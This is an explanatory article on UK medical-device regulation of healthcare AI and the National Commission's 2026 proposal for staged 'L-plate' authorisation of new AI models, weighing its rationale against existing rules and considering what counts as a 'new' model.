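# "L plates" for new healthcare AI: the UK National Commission's proposal for staged authorisation

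## How medical AI is approved in Britain today

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, as well as pacemakers, hip prostheses and bandages. The government's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. In September 2026, an advisory body set up by the MHRA proposed adding a supervised first stage for new AI models (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The official press release compared the idea to the L plates on a learner driver's car.

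In England, Scotland and Wales, medical AI follows the same approval route as other medical devices. (Northern Ireland applies EU device rules.) A made-up but ordinary product that would take this route is a small British company's program that flags chest X-rays that may show lung cancer.

### When software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The law lists these purposes as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease; doing much the same for injuries and disabilities; investigating, replacing or modifying part of the anatomy or a physiological process; and controlling conception. A product's intended purpose is whatever its manufacturer claims for it on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. Software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it or because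 it contains a large language model.

Two examples in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) show that a manufacturer's claims can determine whether a product is a medical device. Both concern AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. The first scribe summarises the conversation, and the doctor checks and edits the summary before it goes into the patient's record. This is administrative work, so the scribe is not a medical device. The second does the same job but is a medical device, only because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A company that makes medical claims in a sales presentation cannot avoid medical device law by adding that the product is not for diagnosis.

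There are harder cases than these, but the X-ray reader is not one of them, since finding cancer is its whole selling point.

### Risk classes and self-declaration

The company next works out the product's risk class. Class I is low risk, Classes IIa and IIb are medium and Class III is high, as the government sets out in *Medical devices: how to comply with legal requirements in Great Britain*. Software still falls under classification rules that Britain took over from a 1993 EU directive. These rules are lenient by default, because they put a program in Class I unless a specific rule puts it in a higher class.

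The rule that matters most for diagnostic AI puts a product in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA reads that phrase broadly, to include software that makes a diagnosis by itself, software that supplies decisive information for one, and software whose maker claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. A tool that estimates the probability of a disease would qualify if doctors are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. The X-ray reader is therefore almost certainly Class IIa.

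The manufacturer of a Class I device assesses the device itself. Once satisfied that it meets the legal requirements, the manufacturer writes a declaration saying so, puts on the UKCA mark (the British conformity mark) and registers the device with the MHRA. The manufacturer must hold clinical data to support its claims, but no outside organisation checks the evidence before the device goes on sale. The exception is a device that is sterile or has a measuring function, where an outside organisation checks only those aspects.

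According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that manufacturers had self-declared many AI-enabled devices as Class I, so the risks and benefits to patients are poorly understood. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before they are deployed.

The rules for classifying devices may change soon. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before a device goes on sale. These would bring British requirements close to current EU ones, according to *UK Medical Devices Reform* by the law firm Hogan Lovells, and Hill (2026) counts software among the products that would face stronger requirements. Another law firm, Hill Dickinson, expects the new classification rules to move some devices into different classes (*Update to the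 medical devices regulatory regime*). A program that moved up from Class I would need an outside assessment for the first time. The draft had no legal force when the firms wrote, and Trotter and Read, in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, expect a delay of around six months before even the market access provisions begin.

### Approved bodies, the mark and the register

Because the X-ray reader is in Class IIa, the company needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. The company's own declaration that it complies is not enough. The approved body reviews the manufacturer's clinical evidence, risk management, manufacturing and quality systems, labelling and instructions.

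*Medical devices: conformity assessment and the UKCA mark* lists four forms of assessment that a company can choose from for a Class IIa device. The approved body can test each product or batch, audit production, audit final inspection, or audit the whole quality system. These options were plainly designed for factories. A software company has no batches to sample, so an audit of the whole quality system is probably the natural choice. For a Class III device, the approved body must also examine the individual product's design file as part of that audit.

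The law accepts clinical evidence from a trial of the product itself or from published results for a similar device, if the manufacturer can show that the two devices are equivalent. The evidence has to show that the product is safe enough for the people it is meant for. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the health minister Merron (2025) took this duty to cover two familiar weaknesses of medical AI. One is poor generalisability, where a model does worse on patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, and the other is bias against particular groups. The manufacturer of the X-ray reader might therefore have to show that it works on images from several makes of scanner, and that it works about as well for women as for men.

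If the approved body is satisfied, it issues the certificate. The company then signs its declaration of conformity, adds the UKCA mark with the approved body's number beneath it, and registers the reader with the MHRA. A foreign company would also have to appoint a UK representative, who registers the device and answers the MHRA's requests for documents. Selling an unregistered device is unlawful. Anyone can find the reader's risk class and manufacturer in the MHRA's public database. The database doesn't necessarily give the reader's intended use, and Merron had no plans to make manufacturers publish it.

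The MHRA itself has not decided at any point that the X-ray reader works, although a new medicine does need a licence from the agency. For most devices, the MHRA keeps the register and polices the market, while the manufacturer (in Class I) or an approved body (in the higher classes) decides whether the device meets the law. The MHRA influences that decision only indirectly, by designating and monitoring the approved bodies, and it can intervene over the marketing and supply of a device, according to its *Regulating medical devices in the UK*. Any scheme in which a regulator widens or narrows permission for a particular AI model has to start from this arrangement. The government has asked Parliament for powers that could one day replace it with licences from the MHRA, but the MHRA said in September 2026 that the amendments change nothing immediately and that the UKCA system stays while it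 develops a replacement.

Most devices appear to reach the British market by another route, the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Where those rules require an outside check, a notified body (the EU's version of an approved body) carries it out, and Britain accepts its certificate. Existing law ends this acceptance in 2028 or 2030, depending on the device. On 21 October 2026, however, the MHRA announced a plan to indefinitely accept devices that comply with current EU regulations, without an extra British review before sale. The plan still needs legislation and a vote in Parliament, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Law (2026) reported in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* that the plan effectively sets aside the earlier idea of requiring a separate British mark by 2030.

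*Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, from the Scottish innovation organisation InnoScot Health, puts the share of devices affected at around 90%. If a similar share arrives on a CE mark, then for most devices in Britain, any outside check came from an organisation that the MHRA does not oversee. The MHRA can still use its enforcement powers on CE-marked devices once they are on sale.

### After the device goes on sale

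The manufacturer must monitor its product from the first sale onwards, a duty known as post-market surveillance. Stricter rules took effect on 16 June 2025, and the MHRA's *Call for Evidence* (2025) lists their requirements. The manufacturer must run a surveillance system according to a written plan, report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them and report its conclusions. It must correct faults and send safety notices to affected customers. It must also report any significant increase in less serious incidents that it need not report individually, and summarise the product's safety record in a report whose form depends on the product's risk class.

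With the 2025 changes, the government wants manufacturers to notice trends earlier and the MHRA to act on them sooner, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*. The new rules specify how companies should collect the data, but the duty remains the manufacturer's, which is awkward for AI. If the X-ray reader misses a tumour and the patient's treatment starts months late, that could well be a serious incident. The company did not see the patient, though, and will usually learn of the miss only if somebody at the hospital traces it to the software and tells them.

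The company may have to repeat an earlier step if it later changes the product. If it wants the reader to look for tuberculosis as well as cancer, it has to rewrite its statement of intended purpose, and the approved body has to review the change. If the change alters the original balance of risk and benefit, the approved body may need to reassess the documentation, according to the NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*.

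### Use on patients before certification

Devices that have not finished this route can already reach patients, usually through a clinical investigation, a study that tests the device on patients to find out whether it meets the legal requirements. The MHRA is involved with the individual product from the start, and the manufacturer must notify it at least 60 days before the study begins. The device carries no UKCA mark, and its label must say that it is exclusively for clinical investigation. The manufacturer also draws up a statement about the device, which no third party has to check.

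The device must meet all the ordinary requirements except those the study is meant to test, and the manufacturer must take precautions to protect the patients. The company behind the X-ray reader could, for example, supply the uncertified version to a few hospitals to study whether radiologists catch more cancers with the software than without it. This would not legally count as placing the product on the market, and the study would not give the company the right to sell the reader for ordinary care.

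The other way, for urgent needs, is exceptional use. Under the MHRA's *Exceptional use of non-UKCA marked medical devices*, a manufacturer can ask to supply a non-compliant device to protect a patient's health when there is no legitimate alternative. The agency can also let an uncertified device onto the market to protect public health. It considers each application individually, sets conditions and a time limit, and expects the manufacturer to keep working towards full compliance. The MHRA's *Exceptional Use Authorisation* states explicitly that this is not an alternative route to market. The X-ray reader would probably fail the test of having no legitimate alternative, because a radiologist can read the image instead.

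Exceptional use resembles a provisional licence in some ways, since the permission is temporary, conditional and tied to further progress. But it must be justified by need, not just by a product's promise. A hospital interested in an uncertified AI reader can take part in a study of it, but cannot start using it routinely on every patient with a cough.

### NICE and the hospital's decision to buy

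A UKCA or CE mark allows the company to sell the reader. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately judges whether new digital technologies, including AI, are useful to the NHS. A product that NICE recommends can receive funding and go into use across the country. The reader could do everything its label claims and still be of little use to the NHS, for instance if it flagged so many healthy lungs that radiologists saved no time.

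The hospital then makes its own decision. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells NHS organisations to check what an AI scribe can do and whether it has the right certification for that. Buyers can also ask for more than the law requires. Suppliers of AI scribes used to need a Class I registration to join an NHS supplier list, as the Royal College of Physicians pointed out when it objected to the MHRA's decision that some scribes are not medical devices.

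Hospitals have good reason to do some checks of their own. Merron acknowledged that AI products may be more sensitive than other devices to local differences in equipment and patient mix. At that point, the MHRA planned to issue guidance on best practice, including staged deployment and on-site tests before full use. Merron also agreed that hospitals and manufacturers should settle in advance how to monitor a product and what to do if it has to be withdrawn, but regarded this as a matter for procurement rather than device law. The arrangements for reading X-rays when an AI reader goes out of service therefore depend on the hospital's contract.

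## What the Commission proposed, and why

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission) published its report on 10 September 2026. One of its 44 recommendations is staged authorisation, under which a new AI model would first be used with patients under close supervision and tight limits, and permission to use it would widen as evidence from real care accumulated. The UK government accepted all 44 less than four weeks later (*Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

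### The recommendation

*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the MHRA's press release for the report, covers staged authorisation in three sentences. The Commission wants the MHRA to introduce it for "new AI models". These would first be used under "close supervision and tight guardrails", and would receive "fuller authorisation" only after proving safe and effective in practice. The Commission hopes that patients in the UK will be the first in the world to get promising models, with the risks controlled at every step.

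According to HTN's summary of the report, a staged pathway would need suitable ways to put a model into use, such as partnerships with healthcare providers that can show enough "AI readiness" (roughly, the systems and skills to deploy AI safely). HTN, a health technology news site, says the pathway would also need additional risk controls, such as restricted sites or compulsory human checks. Evidence from this provisional stage would then support full authorisation.

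The press release uses the word "fuller" where HTN's account uses "full". The difference may be accidental, but the two words suggest different schemes. "Fuller" leaves room for several steps, such as five hospitals, then fifty, then any hospital that wants the product, while "full" could mean a single step from the provisional stage to the open market.

Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes five of the other recommendations. Each is a single sentence that gives a general direction, with no numbers or deadlines. One, for example, is that the MHRA should "consider a function-based approach" to medical software. If the Commission's recommendation on staged authorisation is equally general, the MHRA will have to decide how many sites and patients to allow, and for how long.

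The comparison with L plates comes from the press release, and Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* repeated it the same day. HTN, which quotes the report several times, describes a staged authorisation pathway but doesn't mention learner drivers. The rules for learner drivers are probably a poor guide to what the Commission intended.

It is less clear whether the proposal would tighten the present rules or loosen them, and the official summary is compatible with either. The MHRA put it under a heading about faster access to AI, separate from the heading on tougher powers to protect patients. A provisional stage could allow the X-ray reader into hospitals before it has its certificate, but it would be a new requirement for a self-declared Class I program.

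In the report's foreword, on the MHRA website, the Commission's two chairs say they want a system that keeps out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". The proposal is in some tension with that aim, because a model in the provisional stage has not yet shown that it is ready. It makes sense only if "ready" can mean ready for monitored use in some hospitals and with some patients.

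### Who sat on the Commission

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 as an expert body without statutory powers, so it could recommend rules but not make them. Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham, chaired it. Its deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England.

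The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) lists 14 people under attendance, two of them absent. Several are NHS doctors or academics, including Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Raymond Chua runs Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, and Barry Stein leads clinical innovation at an American hospital group. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, a health policy think tank that was the Commission's research partner. Richard Susskind is a legal scholar known for work on how AI will change the professions.

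The Commission was nominally independent but had close ties to the MHRA, the regulator it advised. The MHRA hosted it and provided its secretariat. One member, Paul Goldsmith, was a non-executive director of the MHRA, and the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired one of the four working groups. These ties are natural for an advisory body, but the MHRA had an interest in the outcome. It does not currently approve most individual devices, and staged authorisation would presumably give it a larger role.

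Industry took part mostly indirectly. The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* promised experts from big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, but none of the 14 listed posts is at such a company. Vendors took part mainly through the technology working group, which Lawrence chaired. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, contributed to that group.

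Over the year, the Commission gathered views from more than 12,000 people through an open call for evidence, polling by Ipsos, roundtables with professionals and companies, and workshops where members of the public discussed the issues at length.

### From early access to staged authorisation

The idea of giving patients a device before its full assessment predates the Commission. In a pilot scheme for innovative devices, the MHRA could issue an Unmet Clinical Need Authorisation, which gave patients controlled access to a product that had not been through a full conformity assessment. By August 2025, the MHRA was using lessons from the pilot to plan an early access service for medical technologies (MHRA, 2025). To qualify for the pilot's authorisation, a product had to meet a need that existing care did not. The models in the September 2026 press release only have to be new and promising,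 which is a much easier condition to meet.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare first met on 15 October 2025 and planned to meet monthly until May 2026, according to its *Summary minutes* (2025). Its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record that members discussed AI that might go well beyond today's X-ray readers and match human health professionals in many domains, and agreed that regulation should prepare for it now.

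Two discussion papers at the Commission's sixth meeting, on 20 March 2026, outlined something like staged authorisation. One proposed accrediting healthcare providers with a high level of AI readiness so that they could offer AI systems to patients earlier. The other proposed a pathway for deploying "earlier-stage" AI systems while keeping the confidence of healthcare professionals. Together, the papers contain most of what HTN later reported: early deployment, selected providers and some means of limiting risk.

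Denniston stressed throughout the discussion that the proposals were meant to stimulate thinking and "were not under active development". Members disagreed about how good and feasible they were. They agreed that someone would first have to define "AI readiness" and "novel", and that using early-stage systems at scale would need better post-market surveillance. Members also said that early access should not relieve manufacturers of the duty to demonstrate safety, performance and better patient outcomes. They suggested a fast way of settling disputes so that long court cases would not interrupt access.

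Less than six months later, the idea was a formal recommendation. As of March, the full Commission had two more meetings scheduled, one in April on professional practice and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) and one in May on the recommendations as a whole. The working groups may have done more in between, but the members had little time to turn two exploratory papers into a detailed scheme. This could be why the reported version leaves so much to the MHRA.

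### What the call for evidence found

The MHRA (2025) opened the call for evidence on 18 December 2025 and closed it on 2 February 2026. The MHRA (2026) received 761 responses, 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations (the others did not say). Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals together made up 59% of the individuals. Healthcare providers and industry together made up 37% of the organisations, and 62% of the organisations did not develop a healthcare AI product.

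HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. A majority in every group disagreed, but 46% of patient and public respondents did so strongly, compared with 5% of those in industry. Smaller majorities overall found the rules on clinical evidence (61%) and post-market surveillance (65%) inadequate.

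These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because people who answer a six-week government consultation are not a random sample and many have presumably never dealt with a conformity assessment. Some healthcare professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem to the MHRA, already covers AI-enabled devices. The MHRA presents the results as a description of respondents' views and does not draw conclusions about how well the system works.

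The responses are more useful for showing what people wanted changed, because the groups disagreed about this. Asked about the framework's effect on innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More healthcare providers found it restrictive than loose (48% against 38%), and more healthcare professionals found it loose than restrictive (52% against 37%).

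Staged authorisation appeals to a body that has to answer both complaints, because a company gets its model into hospitals sooner and patients get closer supervision of it than they would otherwise have. But the patients who called the rules too loose were not asking for earlier access to less proven models, and one medical royal college wrote that "speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety". Those patients might well accept the provisional stage as an extra check on products that could already go on sale, but they would be harder to persuade if it let products bypass an existing check.

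### The case for widening permission in steps

The Commission's reasoning starts with how fast AI changes, a point Tallon also made in June 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry on innovation in the NHS. According to HTN, Tallon said that medical regulation has historically rested on four assumptions, all of which AI will change significantly. The first is that development takes a long time. Medicines take many years to reach the market, whereas AI is developed much faster.

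Rapid updates are a problem for regulators because a study tests only one version of a product. If a company improves its model every six months and a proper clinical study takes two years, the results will apply to a model that is four versions old. Doctors then have to choose between the tested version and a newer one that is probably better. A company can avoid this by freezing its product, as the maker of the X-ray reader might do, but then patients go without the improvements. In the passages that HTN quotes, the Commission argues that AI models need regular upkeep to stay safe and effective, and that the current framework does not make this easy.

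The Commission also says that AI products may "perform differently in different settings" because they rely on the data, workflows, people and organisations around them. The X-ray reader could do well at a teaching hospital with new scanners and worse at a small hospital that takes many of its images at the bedside with a portable machine. Staff also affect the results, since a radiologist who studies the image before looking at the software's answer will catch mistakes that a colleague who looks at the answer first may miss.

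Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in live NHS use, supports this from experience, saying in the press release that performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company would also gain from rules that require more monitoring. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), by the Cambridge University programme ai@cam, says that asking whether a model is safe is not enough, and that a hospital also has to ask, "Is this system being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose?"

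If all that is right, tests before sale will miss some problems. The MHRA has some evidence of this from the AI Airlock, a sandbox where regulators and developers try out ways of regulating medical AI. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase showed real-world performance "can be difficult to replicate in controlled settings". The MHRA concluded that monitoring after sale is critical, but also that companies should design their tests before sale around the conditions in which hospitals will use the product. Better tests may therefore close some of the gap between test results and real-world performance.

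Some faults are too rare for a typical study to find reliably. If a fault affects one patient in 5,000, a study of 300 patients has only about a 6% chance of encountering it. For a 95% chance, the study would need around 15,000 patients. Five hospitals that each take 100 chest X-rays a day would reach that number in a month, though somebody would still have to notice the fault when it occurred. The same arithmetic applies to drugs and hip implants, but a drug's formula normally stays the same while the evidence accumulates.

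The Commission concludes that permission should grow with evidence from use. This doesn't quite follow from the claims about AI. It also requires that results from the provisional stage help predict later performance, which the argument itself gives reason to doubt. If performance depends heavily on the setting, success in a few well-prepared hospitals is a poor guide to the rest. AI-ready hospitals are, more or less by definition, unlike the hospitals that will struggle with the software. The proposal can still work, but only if some of the later steps take the model into ordinary hospitals before it receives full authorisation. Expanding directly from the best-prepared hospitals to all hospitals would leave the most doubtful cases untested.

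### Whether existing law already does this

British law already provides for clinical investigations of uncertified devices and for post-market surveillance of devices on sale. Together, these seem to cover nearly everything in the press release. A sceptic could reasonably say that the MHRA should improve these tools before creating another.

A clinical investigation is the closer match. It can restrict sites and patients, require a doctor to check every output and stop if something goes wrong. But it is a study with an end date, and even a good result does not let the company move on to ordinary care. Studies also tend to attract keen staff who follow a protocol, and the AI Airlock found it hard to generalise from such controlled settings. A provisional stage in routine care would come closer to normal conditions, where doctors are tired and some patients are atypical.

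How much closer depends on whether the provisional stage would count as research. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which regulates health research, told the Commission that people need more clarity about when work with AI is research (HRA, 2026). If gathering evidence on a provisional model is research, hospitals may need much the same approvals as for a clinical investigation, and the new pathway would save less time than its supporters hope. If it isn't, patients could lose protections they would have had in a study.

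Post-market surveillance covers routine care, but it starts when the product can already be used in every hospital in the country. It also works best when something visibly breaks. The trade body ABHI made this point in its response to the call for evidence, noting that many AI products already come under the existing rules but that traditional enforcement suits tangible failures. Software does harm more indirectly, through misleading outputs, bias, gradual drift in performance or users who trust it too much. Hospital staff will report an infusion pump that stops working the same day, but they may not report an X-ray reader that has become slightly worse at spotting small tumours for a year.

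ABHI's intended remedy was performance monitoring and analysis of real-world data, which doesn't require staged authorisation. The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring of AI-enabled devices throughout their working life. The sceptic is therefore right about a good deal, since most of the monitoring that the provisional stage calls for could happen under stricter post-market surveillance.

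Staging would change the default. Under post-market surveillance, a certified product stays on sale everywhere unless somebody finds evidence of a problem, whereas a provisional product would stay restricted until the company has evidence that it is safe. The difference is greatest when there is no evidence either way, which is probably the usual situation with a new model in its first months. This change seems to be the best answer to the objection, but only if the MHRA refuses to widen permission when the data are missing or poor.

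### Learner drivers and AI systems

Britain gives a provisional driving licence to almost anyone who is old enough and can see well enough, even if they have never driven. The Commission is very unlikely to want such a low bar for medical AI, given its members' views in March on the duties of manufacturers. A new model would presumably already have performed well on stored data, like a learner who has spent a hundred hours on a simulator.

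A learner driver's supervisor has held a full licence for at least three years, sees the same road as the learner, can pull the handbrake and has a strong personal reason to stay alert. Some medical AI allows this kind of supervision, since a radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the software. Supervising a program that sorts thousands of scans by urgency is much harder, because an urgent scan ranked too low goes to the bottom of the pile, where nobody will look at it for days. Healthcare professionals who answered the call for evidence also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence. ai@cam warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

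Restrictions on where learners may drive apply well to healthcare AI. A learner may drive on a motorway only with a professional instructor in a car with dual controls. A hospital could similarly avoid using a provisional model for children, or in emergencies when nobody has time to check its answer.

Staged authorisation differs from learning to drive in two ways. A learner driver's hours of practice don't count towards the test result, which an examiner decides after watching for about 40 minutes. Under staged authorisation, the supervised period is itself the test, because the model's safety has to be demonstrated during it. Learner drivers also improve with practice, whereas an AI model that its maker has fixed before release does not learn from the X-rays it reads. Only the hospital, the company and the regulator learn during the supervised period.

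Drivers can also lose their licence if they collect six penalty points within two years of passing their first test, and must then return to being learners. An equivalent rule for AI is easy to imagine, and the Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. But taking away one driver's licence mostly affects one household, whereas withdrawing a model affects every hospital that uses it, perhaps including some that no longer have enough staff to manage without it.

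A learner driver is one person in one car, but the same AI model can work in 150 hospitals at once and make the same mistake in all of them. Suppose the X-ray reader wrongly clears one patient in 2,000, and the missed tumours take six months to come to light. Five hospitals taking 100 X-rays a day each would miss about 45 cancers in that time, and 150 such hospitals would miss about 1,350. The longer a mistake stays hidden, the more there is to gain from starting with a few hospitals. Staging helps much less with mistakes that staff spot immediately, because they would notice the problem after a similar number of errors in five hospitals or in 150.

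Having many copies also helps, because experience with a model in one hospital is evidence about the same model in another, at least where the equipment and patients are similar. A regulator that pooled the results could learn about a model far faster than an examiner learns about a driver, since one learner's clean record is not evidence about the next learner.

The comparison with learner drivers is weakest when it comes to updates. A driver is the same person after passing the test, but a company can replace its model under the same product name, and the new version may be better on average but worse for some group of patients. If every update returned a product to the provisional stage, one that changes every few months might never leave it, but if no update did, the evidence from that stage would gradually stop describing the model in use.

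The members heard about one possible solution at their March meeting, when an MHRA official presented predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer sets out in advance the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will make and control them, and how it will assess their effects. Perhaps a model could keep its authorisation after changes within the plan, but return to more supervised use after any other change. The members asked how much performance data regulators would see through these plans, and agreed on the need to consider how to build post-market surveillance into them. A hospital would also have to know which version it is running. Robinson lists a separate recommendation that the MHRA introduce ways to identify AI-enabled devices in use, including version control.

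## Which AI systems would count as new

The Commission recommended staged authorisation for "new AI models", a phrase that the MHRA did not define in its press release. Six months earlier, the Commission's members had discussed "novel" and "earlier-stage" AI systems and agreed that "novel" still needed a definition. A company will want its product to count as new if the provisional stage gets it into hospitals sooner, but will call it a minor variation on something familiar if the stage restricts a product that could otherwise go on sale everywhere.

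### What "new" could mean

The simplest reading is that any newly trained model counts as new. This fits the wording of the press release best, but it is so broad that it would include the tenth product for a task hospitals have used software to do for many years.

"Novel" suggests a narrower category of technology that regulators have little experience of. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the technology working group, said in the press release that generative AI differs from the medical technologies regulators have dealt with before because it can behave differently in different circumstances. He was arguing for continuous monitoring, but the same reasoning could justify a cautious start. The difficulty is that nobody can say exactly when a technology stops being novel.

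A third possible meaning of "new" is a new intended use. Existing law supports this meaning most, because a product's legal status already depends on its intended purpose. The MHRA tells makers of AI scribes to reconsider whether device law applies each time they change the product. But neither the press release nor the March minutes connects intended use with staged authorisation.

A familiar product could also count as new when it moves to a different setting, such as an X-ray reader that moves from a teaching hospital to a GP surgery. The Commission's argument that AI performs differently in different places supports this reading. But if a product counted as new at every hospital that adopted it, no product would leave the provisional stage. Differences between settings seem more useful for deciding how fast to widen permission than for deciding which products start with restrictions.

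Finally, "new" could mean that a system works more independently of clinicians than earlier ones did. An X-ray reader whose answers a radiologist checks differs greatly from one that sends patients home by itself, even if both use the same model. The support for this meaning is indirect. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients want AI that supports clinicians and does not replace them, and the members planned to discuss a paper on agentic AI in April.

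The other phrase in the minutes of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, "earlier-stage", may be the most useful, because it refers to how much people know about a product. A technically ordinary model can have very little evidence behind it. The MHRA could ask whether the existing evidence still predicts how a product will perform, whatever has changed about it. This test would match the purpose of the provisional stage better than any of the five meanings alone, but it would require a judgement on each product, and companies would find it harder to know in advance whether theirs counted as new.

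### Three products that device law already covers

Suppose a second company launches a chest X-ray reader much like the one hospitals already use. Device law covers both in the same way, and the second is new only in being a new model. Staged authorisation could therefore apply to it if "new" is taken literally, but probably not under the other interpretations.

Compulsory staging would put a new AI system under restrictions that its older competitor never faced, even if the new system were better. But two systems with similar average scores can miss different tumours because they learned from different images. The older system's record is therefore some evidence about the new one, but less than one bandage's record would be about a similar bandage. A short provisional stage might be reasonable. Either way, the Commission's proposal for continuous monitoring would cover both products.

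ABHI (2026) would probably want less than that. In its response to the call for evidence, the trade body argued that "locked" algorithms, which don't change by themselves after release, carry risks similar to those of traditional software, and that existing surveillance may be enough for them. It wanted heavier monitoring for algorithms that update themselves.

In the second case, the maker of an approved tool replaces the language model inside it. The name, label and screens stay the same, so a doctor may not notice the change. Of the five meanings, only "new model" clearly covers this. Under existing law, the replacement is a change to a device and may require reassessment, but ABHI complained that British guidance does not make clear which changes are significant.

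According to HTN, the Commission wants the MHRA to provide clear ways of managing and authorising changes in advance. One candidate is the predetermined change control plan. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, the agency supports these plans, although the 2002 Regulations do not yet formally provide for them. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) explains that NHS England has used the AI Airlock to try new regulatory ideas on a language-model tool. A plan could perhaps cover a complete change of model, but only if its tests could find faults in a model that did not exist when the manufacturer wrote the tests.

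AI scribes commonly run on the same language models as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. If a developer retired one of these models, many medical products would have to replace it and could become "new" in the same month.

The third case is a symptom checker, an app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes. Its manufacturer has declared it Class I and has sold it for five years. The law covers the app, but no outside organisation has checked the evidence for it. Its class may be wrong under the present rules, because the MHRA says that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as "direct diagnosis" when the user is a layperson, which would put the app in Class IIa.

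Staged authorisation would do little about the version of this app on people's phones, because it isn't new in any of the five senses, though a replacement model might qualify. Reclassification is the more relevant proposal. The Commission wants a classification system that considers clinical risk and the device's whole life, and that addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I while remaining proportionate for low-risk devices. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* describes an MHRA plan to move software up from Class I, so the regulator already favoured this kind of change.

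### A scribe before and after it suggests diagnoses

An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises is not a medical device. Under the MHRA's guidance of July 2026, it can also put its notes into structured fields, draft a discharge letter or suggest clinical codes without becoming one, provided that a clinician reviews the result and the software adds no clinical conclusions of its own. For example, the scribe can suggest the code for asthma if the doctor says "asthma", but working out from a conversation about wheezing that the patient probably has asthma goes beyond what the MHRA describes as administrative.

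Staged authorisation therefore could not cover the basic scribe without a change in the law or a separate scheme for products that aren't devices. The Commission's remit went beyond devices to matters such as clinical practice and how organisations govern AI, but the Commission addressed this recommendation to the MHRA. It also proposed updating the definition of a medical device to make clearer when the law covers software. The updated definition could be wider, narrower or the same but in plainer words.

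The scribe's manufacturer might then add a button for "generated insights", which suggests diagnoses and treatments. In a nearly identical example, the MHRA treats the product as a medical device, even though the screen warns that the insights do not replace traditional diagnosis. If doctors are meant to rely on the suggestions, the scribe is probably in Class IIa.

The language model may be identical before and after the button appears. A literal reading of "new AI models" would then miss the change, even though a mistake by the software can now do much more harm. This seems the best argument for counting a new intended use as new. The case is realistic, because the MHRA warns that the flexible technology in these products lets manufacturers add more complex uses quickly. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes an exercise that examined how a product's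 functions, connections to other systems and real-world use can change its scope and classification.

A generative scribe can also produce a diagnosis that nobody asked for. According to the MHRA, unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, but manufacturers should design their products to stay within their stated purpose. A scribe could therefore occasionally produce a diagnosis and still not count as a medical device.

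### Chatbots and agents

The legal test for a general chatbot is the same as for a scribe. If its maker makes no medical claims, it is probably not a medical device, however many people ask it about their chest pain. But the MHRA expects manufacturers of scribes to consider what a reasonable user would expect, given the product's design and presentation. On that approach, a company that added a health section and invited users to upload their blood tests would have a weaker case that its chatbot is not a medical device than a company that offered only a blank text box.

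It is hard to see how staged authorisation could work for the general version of a chatbot, which people already have on their phones and use without a clinician. Minutes of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare show that members discussed direct-to-consumer AI in December 2025, but under the heading of oversight after products go on sale. With a clearer definition of a medical device, chatbot makers would at least know which features bring their products under the law.

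If the company sold hospitals a version for assessing patients, that version would have a medical purpose and could enter the provisional stage. Oddly, a patient in the hospital would get the model's advice under close supervision, but could then go home and ask the same model the same question with no supervision.

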